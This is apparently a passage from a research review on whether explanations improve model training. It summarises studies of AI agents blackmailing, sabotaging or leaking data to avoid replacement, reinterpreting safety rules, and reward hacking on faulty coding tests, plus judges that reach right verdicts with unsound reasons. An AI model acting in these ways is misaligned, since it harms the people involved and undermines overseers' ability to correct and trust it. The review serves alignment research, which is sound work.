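In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022), Chen, He and colleagues tested models that first select the relevant parts of a text and then answer using only those parts. After training, they added a distracting sentence to each text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a positive review of a beer. On beer reviews, this lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 34.3 points and the accuracy of two selecting models by less than 6 points. The selecting models also lost less accuracy than the ordinary model on three of the other four tasks, but more on hotel reviews.

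Chen and colleagues then trained one of the selecting models on passages in which people had marked the relevant sentences. The drops became larger, which they present as a sign that human explanations don't guarantee robustness. The underlying scores give a slightly different picture:

| Task | No distractor: trained without and with human marks | Distractor added: trained without and with human marks |
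|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 87.8%, 90.2% | 82.6%, 81.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 65.4%, 68.7% | 63.6%, 63.7% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 77.1%, 86.5% | 56.5%, 56.5% |

Human marks improved the models' performance on normal texts but made almost no difference on texts with a distractor. Adding a distractor lowered performance more for models trained with the marks, mostly because they started higher. So the marks taught the models what to look for but didn't teach them to ignore distractors.

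The researchers had more success when they directly taught the models what to ignore. They inserted random sentences from Wikipedia into the training passages and trained the models not to select them. This raised the accuracy of the fact-checking model trained on human marks from 81.4% to 86.1% when the distractor was present. In the summary example, the equivalent is the comment "length and tone do not matter", which is the one reviewers are least likely to write.

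### The same cheeses, different values

Some developers write a document describing how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. In the best-known recent experiment, *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss such a specification, then fine-tuned them on examples of the desired behaviour. They expected the documents to affect what a model learns from the examples.

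To test this, they wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. The preferences reflected a liking for affordable, accessible things in one specification and for things associated with American culture in the other. They trained one copy of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second. They then trained both copies on the same chat transcripts, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

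The model given the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, where it had seen no examples. The model given the America documents gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. The transcripts fit both values, and the documents determined which one each model extended to new cases.

However, documents about affordability might make a model favour affordable things even without the cheese transcripts. Li and colleagues tested this by training models on only the documents and general instruction data. These models showed the intended values less strongly than models also trained on the transcripts.

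Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined this more closely by rerunning the experiment on six models. Let $T$ be how strongly a model shows the value in the test. To find out whether the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese transcripts, they calculated

$$I = \big(T_{\text{documents and cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}}\big) - \big(T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{neither}}\big)$$

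The first bracket is the effect of the cheese transcripts on a model that has already trained on the documents, and the second is their effect on a model that hasn't. If the documents only push the model towards affordability directly, the brackets are equal and $I$ is zero. If they also lead the model to treat the cheese preferences as a sign of thrift, $I$ is positive. An asterisk marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

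| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

Seven of the 12 results are positive by more than chance would easily explain, although Baines and colleagues regard one of these as marginal. None is clearly negative. The documents sometimes changed what models learned from the same preferences, but the effect was generally small, and a model could show it for one value and not the other. Even when $I$ is positive, a model's score can fall. The cheese transcripts made OLMo with the America documents less pro-American, and $I$ was positive only because they lowered the score even more in the model without documents.

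Baines and colleagues' findings make the cheese experiment weaker evidence about models in general, but they don't overturn the original result. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and the scoring, and they trained each version only once, while Li and colleagues trained each version four times.

### Two ways to run a shipping office

Baines and colleagues got a much clearer effect in an experiment of their own, in which a model assigns trading runs to crews for a fictional shipping office. The model's goal could be either to save money by choosing the cheapest crew or to follow a charter. The charter gives each run to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year, with rules for breaking ties, and never mentions cost.

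Researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who either followed a charter or pursued profit. They then trained all the copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. In later cases where the cheapest crew was not the one the charter required, the model trained on charter documents chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

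The effect was easy to reverse. The researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the two goals conflicted and the dispatcher acted on the goal that the documents didn't favour. The model with charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time. The model with profit documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

A sensible learner would also change its mind here, although Baines and colleagues treat this as brittleness. Only the 164 replacements are evidence of which goal is right, and all of them contradict the documents. As in CoinRun, a few informative examples settled which goal the model learned, while thousands of others were ambiguous. Training should work this way if the replacements are correct.

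This becomes a problem if the labels are mistakes. Real feedback has many more errors than 2%, and some are systematic. If reviewers sometimes prefer a long summary with a wrong date to a short, accurate one, those labels directly support the wrong goal. An explanation that only matters when the other evidence doesn't favor either goal would give little protection against such errors.

The documents also had less effect on rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of these examples but kept them in the documents. Charter documents raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed the two clauses from 19% to 53%, and the rate for a smaller Gemma model from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with general descriptions. Part of the gain may therefore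 come from the examples in the documents rather than from the reasons.

### Agents that are about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested document training on behaviour that matters more for safety. In this test, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this through a harmful act, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary conversations of one question and one answer, so none showed the model declining such an act while using tools.

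The specification in this experiment explained why a model shouldn't act to preserve itself. It discussed how fear of termination can distort judgement, why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means, and what Buddhist ideas about impermanence might offer a model facing replacement. The table shows how often each model behaved harmfully. The middle row shows a strong baseline, fine-tuned on examples with written reasoning as well as good answers.

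| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples alone worked nearly as well as the combination. Baines and colleagues re-evaluated the released models and got similar figures, with rates of 3.3% and 10.7% after documents and examples. The advantage over written reasoning was therefore about 45 points on Qwen2.5 but only about 3 on Qwen3.

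This is good evidence that document training can improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations. It is weaker evidence about how a model chooses between confounded goals, because the researchers didn't write a second set of documents giving different reasons for the same examples, as they did with cheese. The documents also discussed self-preservation, the motive that the test provokes, so the model may have needed to generalize less than the difference between chats and email suggests.

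Baines and colleagues then mixed in fine-tuning examples that contradicted the specification. When 2% of the examples were contradictory, Qwen2.5's rate of harmful behavior rose from 6% to 31% if it had trained on the documents and from 44% to 65% if it hadn't, increases of 25 and 21 points. The model with documents still behaved harmfully much less often, but the documents didn't obviously make it more resistant to contradictory examples. However, the model without documents was already near the rate it had before fine-tuning, so it had little room to get worse. At 20% contradictory examples, even the model with documents was back to that rate.

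More fine-tuning data can also make up for missing documents. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every size and matched the other models with 10 to 60 times fewer examples. But on Qwen3, examples with written reasoning eventually did about as well as documents followed by examples. Both brought harmful behaviour close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Explanations may mainly reduce the amount of data needed when further examples would have revealed the intended goal anyway. If the same features always appear together in the examples, adding more doesn't help, and an explanation could make a lasting difference.

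### Reasons or more detailed rules?

A critique can give a rule without a reason. "The date is wrong" implies that summaries should have correct dates, while "the date is wrong, and readers will plan around it" adds the reason. A reviewer could instead use the extra words for more rules, such as ones about names and totals. Li and colleagues compared these options for specifications. One specification stated five rules. A longer one added the values and motives behind the rules, and a third, as long as the second, split the rules into detailed subrules. They trained each Qwen model on documents about one of the three specifications, then on an equal amount of fine-tuning data.

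Both additions improved behaviour in the replacement scenarios, so reasons weren't the only thing that helped. Reasons had a more distinct effect on what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful act.

| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
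| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons could plausibly matter here because a rule can be ambiguous in a situation its author didn't foresee, and the reason for it rules out some readings. A summarizer given the reason dates matter is less likely to leave out every date to satisfy a rule about them. But on Qwen3, reasons and subrules differed by only 2 points. The comparison also used whole documents about a rule, which can develop a reason far more fully than a sentence in a critique can.

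### From written-to-order explanations to critiques

In all the confounded experiments, the researchers knew which features they had confounded and wrote explanations to separate them. The explanations always named the intended feature and never contradicted each other. Reviewers of real summaries would complain about a date in one, a missing name in another and a clumsy sentence in a third, and some complaints would be wrong. None of the experiments tests the situation where critiques have the greatest advantage over well-chosen labels, which is when nobody has yet noticed that length and accuracy are correlated.

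In the odd-one-out game, the rewards didn't favour shape over texture, and agents learned to pursue whichever one the explanations mentioned. If a developer had intended shape, explanations about texture would have reliably taught the wrong goal. Human feedback could have the same problem because people often misreport the reasons for their choices. A reviewer who keeps mentioning tone because it is easy to comment on may steer the model towards tone even when the labels depend on accuracy.

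Critiques would also provide much less text than documents do. If each of the 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's summarization dataset came with a 20-word critique, the critiques would total about 1.3 million words. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents in the replacement experiments, and a token is usually somewhat shorter than a word. Critiques might have more effect per word, since each one concerns something the model has just done, and that kind of explanation worked best in the odd-one-out game. But the effect there depended on training the agents to predict the explanations, and of the methods for learning from critiques described earlier, only RLTF-FM trains the model to predict critiques.

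Most importantly, none of these studies gives one model critiques and another preference labels on the same outputs. The closest is the odd-one-out game, which compares rewards alone with rewards plus explanations, but the agents without explanations received nothing in their place. A fair comparison would give the model without critiques additional labels that cost as much as the critiques, including labels for pairs that separate the confounded features. In the shipping experiment, 164 informative examples had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents, which suggests that such labels would be hard to outperform.

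## Whether a reason the model states also governs what it does

A summarizer trained on critiques might state that accuracy matters most and still tend to produce long, confident summaries. Two groups published experiments relevant to this gap between statements and behavior in 2026, with opposing results. Researchers at Anthropic found that examples of good conduct worked far better when the responses also gave ethical reasons. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, implanted a belief that their model then expressed on every test, but the belief didn't shape later training as they had hoped. Neither group used critiques, so this evidence is indirect too.

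### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes chose serious misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Claude to stop doing this. The main measure averages three tests in which an AI agent can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

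They first trained the model to imitate correct refusals. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, kept only those in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and fine-tuned Claude on them. The rate fell only to 15%, although every transcript showed the right choice in a situation much like the test.

Next, they gave the assistant an extra instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted, and they deleted the instruction before training. These responses were more likely to discuss ethics and values, and training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

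The difference may arise because a refusal without a stated reason is consistent with several goals. Resisting the temptation fits the goal of not deceiving or harming people, but it also fits the goals of getting on with the assigned task and of being careful in scenarios that look like this one. A refusal explained by an obligation to be honest fits fewer of these goals.

The researchers then tried data that looked much less like the test. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight.

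| Training data | Amount | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals | about 30M tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3M tokens | about 1% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of cases like the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas like those in the test. It almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

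### Reasons or better responses?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. They may be right, but their data don't fully separate the two, because the extra instruction changed the actions as well as the reasons. In the sample response they publish, the assistant discusses its obligations and also plans to document the problem openly and raise it through proper channels. A model that imitates this learns a better way to act along with a reason for it. The filter only ensured that both sets of transcripts avoided the worst act, so their other actions could still differ. Dataset size doesn't explain the gap, since some of the comparisons came out much the same after the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

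The advice data raise the same difficulty. Claude wrote a first answer under an instruction to follow its constitution, then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Without this rewrite, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no training. (Skipping an earlier step that improved the users' questions gave 2%, which is within the margin of error.) The first answers probably contained reasons too, since it is hard to advise someone on a dilemma without giving any. So it isn't enough for the training text to contain reasons. The rewritten answers may have had better reasons, better advice, or both.

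The rewrite is also the part of the method most similar to learning from critiques. As in imitation learning from language feedback, the model trains on a refinement, but here a passage of the constitution guides the refinement instead of a reviewer's comment. The large effect suggests that training on refinements can teach a model much of a standard even though the loss never includes that standard.

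General quality may not explain the results, because training worked even worse when the researchers selected refusals by the scores of their RLHF reward model than when they used the simple filter. But they think this reward model was a poor measure of conduct in such dilemmas, so a better measure of quality might have produced a more useful set of examples.

The success of the advice data is better evidence that reasons matter. Those conversations never show an AI resisting a temptation of its own, so whatever the model learned from them must have been more abstract than an action to copy. It could have learned a set of principles or a character. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour depended on acting as Claude. Thoughtful advice in Claude's voice might extend that character to new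 situations without teaching the model to apply any particular principle. Separating these explanations would require keeping the rewritten advice but removing or swapping its reasons, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test.

The researchers do not claim or believe that their methods for training Claude would reduce the risk of a model learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. This follows from their account of the original problem. Safety training for Claude 4 consisted mostly of chats without tools, and they think the model fell back on expectations from pretraining, such as the plots of science fiction, when it faced unfamiliar agentic dilemmas. On this account, the blackmail came from a gap in training, and no reward had favoured it. In a hackable environment, by contrast, the reward favours the misbehaviour every time it succeeds. The Claude results are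 therefore relevant to goal misgeneralization but give little reason to expect less reward hacking.

### Reciting the constitution and following it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories whose narration gave an AI character's reasons along with its actions. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but training on a large mix of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

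The researchers worried that a model might memorize the constitution without internalizing it. Across many experimental models, they found that those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but the correlation doesn't show that a model acts on what it recalls. The models had trained on different amounts of text, and more documents could improve both recall and behavior without one causing the other.

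They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests that internalization was incomplete. This gap remained after further training on high-quality responses and appeared even in Claude Opus 4.5.

The benefits survived reinforcement learning. The team took four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on constitution documents, and rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The three versions trained on documents kept their advantage, and their alignment continued to improve. But these rewards favoured the same conduct as the documents, and later training that favoured different conduct would be a harder test.

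### Approving of reward hacking

Jose and Stastny (2026) tested such a case in *Shallow Beliefs*. They started from a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning also began to misbehave elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging safety research. This spread from narrow to broad misconduct is called emergent misalignment.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't become broadly misaligned when developers later use it without that prompt. A model rewarded for cheating could learn at least two lessons, "the developers allow this here" and "I am the kind of AI that ignores what developers want", and the prompt makes the first much more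 plausible. Inoculation prompting is thus an example of an explanation changing what a model learns from the same rewards.

Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could supply the explanation in advance, which would be useful when a developer can't control the prompts in later training. They generated about 56,000 documents, totalling 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents mixed with ordinary pretraining text.

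The model appeared to accept the idea. It approved of reward hacking more than the original model did when asked directly, when working on related tasks, and when a hostile prompt or a debate opponent challenged its view. It also gave more favourable judgements of the cheating outputs that the next stage would reward.

That next stage was reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, which a model could pass by cheating. The prompt included hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. The researchers then scored each model's misalignment on ten measures and averaged the scores. Eight measures came from conversations in which an automated auditor probed for bad behaviour. The other two were scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own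 role.

| Training before or during the runs | Misalignment of models that learned to cheat |
|---|---|
| No documents, no inoculation prompt | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Documents approving of reward hacking | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Inoculation prompt, no documents | About the same as models that never learned to cheat |

The documents made the outcome worse. All four runs with documents scored higher than all five untreated runs. If the documents had no effect, only one of 126 equally likely arrangements would give the document runs the four highest scores, so $p \approx 0.008$, the lowest value possible with so few runs.

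Some of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents alone made the model behave worse in the monitoring scenario. Leaving that scenario out didn't change the conclusion ($p = 0.016$). Extra practice at cheating is also an unlikely cause. The models with documents started cheating sooner, but this kind of training barely changes a model further once all attempts at a problem earn the same reward.

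The model's stated view of reward hacking therefore did not govern what it learned from being rewarded for it. This is close to the skeptical view that a model can learn an explanation as a fact without using it, except that the scores rose, and an unused belief should have left them unchanged. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed any benefit from the approving message. Their sample document begins with a well-known case of an AI that drove a boat in circles to collect points instead of racing, presents it as a warning, and only then turns to praise. A model that reads thousands of such texts repeatedly sees reward hacking and talk of AI danger together.

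The result is limited evidence about explanations because it comes from one model and one set of tasks. The documents also presented reward hacking as acceptable, so the experiment doesn't show whether documents explaining why it is harmful would have reduced it. Inoculation prompting may not work everywhere. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, who found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

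### New associations and old ones

Documents did steer later learning in another of Jose and Stastny's experiments. They wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, then trained a fresh copy of Llama on them and ran the same reinforcement learning. The resulting model was much more likely to justify its answers to ethical questions by outcomes. Neither the documents alone nor the reinforcement learning alone had much effect. The rewards never concerned ethics, so the model must have connected learning to cheat with the consequentialism that the documents attributed to cheaters.

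They explain the two outcomes by what the model had learned in pretraining. The model had not strongly associated reward hacking with consequentialism, so the documents could create that association. It presumably had strongly associated reward hacking with misalignment, and 200 million tokens were too few to override something learned from hundreds of billions or more. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites related evidence that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies learned in pretraining.

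The shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues fits this account. Their charter belonged to an invented world, so pretraining had left few associations to override, and the documents strongly affected the model's choices as long as the later examples were ambiguous.

However, the two Llama experiments are not directly comparable. The consequentialism test scored the reasons the model gave for its answers, whereas much of the misalignment score came from what the model did in scenarios. The results might therefore differ partly because changing what a model says is different from changing what it does. Jose and Stastny also acknowledge that their distinction is a simplification, since the approving documents were meant to break an old link but also created a new one between reward hacking and helpfulness.

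Anthropic's results are harder to explain with this account. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail largely to expectations, learned in pretraining, about how AIs behave in stories. If so, those expectations were old associations, and documents and new stories weakened them enough to cut blackmail by more than two-thirds. Old associations can apparently weaken, then, at least when later rewards don't reinforce them.

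This suggests that some lessons will be harder to teach through critiques than others. In ordinary writing, length and confidence often go with knowledge, so a summarizer may start with a tendency to trust long, confident texts. A critique saying that length and tone do not matter would have to override that tendency. "The date is wrong" requires much less change, because a pretrained model already associates wrong dates with bad summaries.

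### The same explanation at the moment of training

An explanation worked when it was given in a few lines of a prompt, but not when the model was trained on 56,000 documents conveying it. The prompts generally worked even on the model already trained on the documents, although one was unreliable there. The most likely reason is that a prompt is in the model's context every time it cheats and earns a reward, while a belief learned from documents is stored in the weights, and the model may not use it when solving a coding problem.

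O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, combined the two approaches. They invented a word to name a special mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs misbehave only in that mode and researchers comment on why. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that put it in the special mode. They removed the word for the tests.

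The combination reduced harmful advice from 49% to 21% and other misaligned behaviour from 41% to 17%. The comparison model had the same prompts during fine-tuning but had never trained on the documents, so the prompts alone can't explain the improvement. The method also worked with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful advice. With the most varied documents, misalignment stayed close to zero in every run when the mode's name was absent. Unlike the documents in *Shallow Beliefs*, these came with a cue that led the model to draw on them during later training.

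Ordinary inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt described the model as an assistant that gives dangerous advice, still worked better overall than preparing the model with documents first. The model gave harmful advice less often afterwards and showed about as much misalignment of other kinds. A developer who can write the training prompts therefore has little reason to add the document step.

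The content of the prompt or document mattered, but in fine-tuning some of the benefit came just from having a separate context to tie the behaviour to. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites earlier work in which meaningless prompts were not very effective. O'Brien and colleagues tested the documents in a similar way by writing versions about harmless habits, such as an AI that relates every question to baking. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, these versions still reduced misalignment by 9 to 13 percentage points, though less than documents about unsafe behaviour did, but they failed in reinforcement learning.

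The misbehavior also spread beyond that context. When O'Brien and colleagues told the finished model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the invented word, harmful advice rose from 21% to 51% and other misalignment from 17% to 37%, which removed nearly all the benefit. The same phrase had no such effect before the harmful fine-tuning, so the model had learned to misbehave in response to cues that only resembled the training prompt.

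Inoculation weakens the effect of training on bad examples by adding a prompt that would excuse the bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report the reverse effect with good examples. They placed an instruction to pursue goals ruthlessly, which normally makes Claude behave worse, before highly aligned responses and trained on both. Including the instruction made the good examples more effective.

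### When later training points elsewhere

Most real training doesn't include the explanation, or a cue for it, at every step. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, examined which effects of training on documents remain after a long stage of training on other skills. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents in which AIs choose the right action, with their reasons for avoiding the alternative. A second copy got the same number of documents in which AIs choose the wrong action, and a third got none. All three then received reasoning training on maths, coding and question answering, without any safety training.

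The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In more realistic conversations, the copies with good and bad examples scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. The copy with good examples did better on a blackmail test, but the copy with bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. The agent tests included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, so this is one of the few studies of document training to measure reward hacking.

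The comparison resembles a swap test. If the content of the documents had governed what the models did, opposite documents should have pushed them in opposite directions. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making the idea of alignment more prominent. However, the documents were fictional scenarios, and a fuller statement of principles might have had a more lasting effect.

Baines and colleagues found more direct signs that a model's statements can differ from its conduct. The shipping model that had abandoned its charter after training with 2% contrary examples could still recall the charter in conversation, and it stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before. But it broke the charter more often as the cost of following it rose, whereas a model trained only on ambiguous examples kept following it.

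They also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning on assignments where both goals earned the same reward. Without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after imitation. The models shifted towards choosing the cheapest crew, perhaps because finding the lowest price is easier than applying the charter's rules in order.

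When the models did reason in writing, they often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, and sometimes quoted phrases that had appeared only in the documents, but they still chose the cheapest crew. Skeptics expect the same mismatch in a summarizer that mentions dates but judges by length. However, Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were ignoring the rules or had forgotten some of them, and a charter with several tie-breaking steps is harder to apply than to quote.

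The difficulty also appears outside small experiments. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company with the most favourable results for teaching reasons, and published this seven months after those results. However, Lindsey was writing about alignment training in general and didn't compare methods that teach reasons with methods that don't.

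Reinforcement learning can also generalize broadly, as document training does. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. This improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered, and the gains held up under adversarial pressure. Training with good rewards in varied situations may achieve much of what developers hope to get from explaining the reasons.

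### What could reconcile the results

Within the range these studies tested, the kind of training text seems to matter more than the amount, although the amount would be the simplest explanation for their differing results. OpenAI's documents ran to about 340 million tokens and their effect still faded, while 3 million tokens of advice had a large effect on Claude. More text even made results worse in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, where the rate of harmful advice rose from a low of 26% with 300 million tokens to 38% with 1.8 billion. They suspect that models absorb the examples of misbehaviour more readily than the condition attached to them. Still, Jose and Stastny say that their 200 million tokens are probably few compared with what developers use to train a model on its constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues expect more documents to bring further gains.

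The strength of prior associations probably matters too, which would explain why documents worked in an invented shipping office and backfired with reward hacking. But researchers have mostly inferred that strength from whether the documents worked. A better test would measure how strongly a model links two traits before training, then check whether that predicts how well documents can separate them. It would also have to vary what later training rewards. Constitution documents kept their effect when rewards favoured the same conduct, while OpenAI's documents lost their effect when the rewards concerned other skills. The charter lost most of its influence when a simpler goal earned the same reward.

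Whether the reason was present during training explains more of the pattern. In Anthropic's refusals and advice, the reason was part of the response that the model learned to imitate. An inoculation prompt is present whenever the model is rewarded for cheating, and O'Brien and colleagues added a cue with the same function. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* and OpenAI's experiment came earlier, and the later training never referred to them.

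However, a reason in the model's written reasoning can shape an update only if the model's choice depends on it. The shipping models had the charter in their reasoning when they earned their rewards, but the rewards still didn't favour following it. An inoculation prompt may easily meet the condition that the choice depends on the stated reason, because it permits what the reward already encourages. A critique often has to counter a tendency that the reward favours, as when a reviewer objects to a wrong date but the scores favour length.

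Critiques are more directly tied to the model's behaviour than documents are, since each is about an output the model has just written. But a critique comes after the output, and only some training methods, such as self-distillation, use the critique itself when updating the weights.

Critiques also have to teach a lesson that lasts after the critique is gone, whereas an inoculation prompt succeeds if the lesson stays tied to the prompt, so that the model stops misbehaving once the prompt is removed. When Song and colleagues merely showed their models critiques between attempts, the lesson mostly didn't last.

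## Whether explanations make the training signal harder to game

Critiques can improve a summarizer's training even if the summarizer learns nothing from them directly, because developers can use them to build a better judge. The reasons in the critiques then only have to influence the judge's scores, and they can do so every time the judge reads a summary. But those scores must still track quality after the summarizer has been trained for a long time to maximize them.

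### Right verdicts without a valid reason

Developers usually train a generative reward model by reinforcement learning on preference labels. The model receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the reviewer's label and 0 otherwise, whatever reasons it writes. With only two options, a guess is right half the time. A model that finds the real flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 80% of the time, and in a quarter of those cases it will have no valid reason. If it had to give a whole number from 0 to 999, as in some maths contests, guessing would add only 0.04 percentage points to the 60%.

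*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI judges reach the correct verdict but give a flawed critique. It compared their critiques with the ones human reviewers had written for HelpSteer3, a public dataset of preference labels with reasons. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from an open judge with 7 billion parameters. In one example, the human reviewer rejected an account of the French Revolution for its historical errors. The judge also rejected it, but called both accounts factually correct and praised the other one's structure.

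These figures may be somewhat too high, since a judge that finds a real fault the reviewer didn't mention can also count as flawed. But comparing critiques with human ones worked better than asking a model whether a critique was sound. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the researchers 92% of the time when it had the human critique for comparison and 73% of the time when it didn't.

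Training on labels alone can make a judge's reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split reviewers' explanations into separate points and measured the share that a judge also raised. Label-only training lowered this share from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% on creative writing, which the training data didn't cover. The share of the judge's reasons that praised the winner without comparing it to the loser also rose, from 17.8% to 62.0%. The researchers argue that this happens because careful checking takes effort and earns hardly more reward than relying on superficial cues.

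This fits the skeptical account, in which a judge takes a shortcut to its verdict and then writes a plausible reason for it. It doesn't yet show that the judge's bad reasons lead to bad policies.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that link in *R-Align* with two open judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The judges scored within one percentage point of each other on three benchmarks of label accuracy. But on HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The researchers then used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose, which is the usual sign of reward hacking.

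Comparing one pair of judges can't establish the cause, since the two differ in size and training. Across all the judges that Lai and colleagues used to train policies, the policies' average performance correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with how often a judge was right for a sound reason, but only at 0.22 to 0.38 with how often it was right for any reason. The difference is large, but it rests on a handful of judges, most of them variants of two Qwen models. Judges with better reasons may also be more capable in general, which could explain the result.

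### Rewarding the judge for its reasons

A more direct test is to train two judges that differ only in whether their reasons earn a reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the judge

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and the critique matches the reviewer's} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the critique counts. Only about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs came with human critiques, so they trained another model to predict the critique bonus for the rest. This step mattered. In an earlier trial, when they rewarded critiques on half the data and only verdicts on the other half, the judge did worse than with labels alone.

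Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a correct verdict earned nothing unless the judge raised some of the reviewer's points. The score was higher when the judge listed those points early. R-Align similarly gives a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and the reasoning agrees with a reference explanation.

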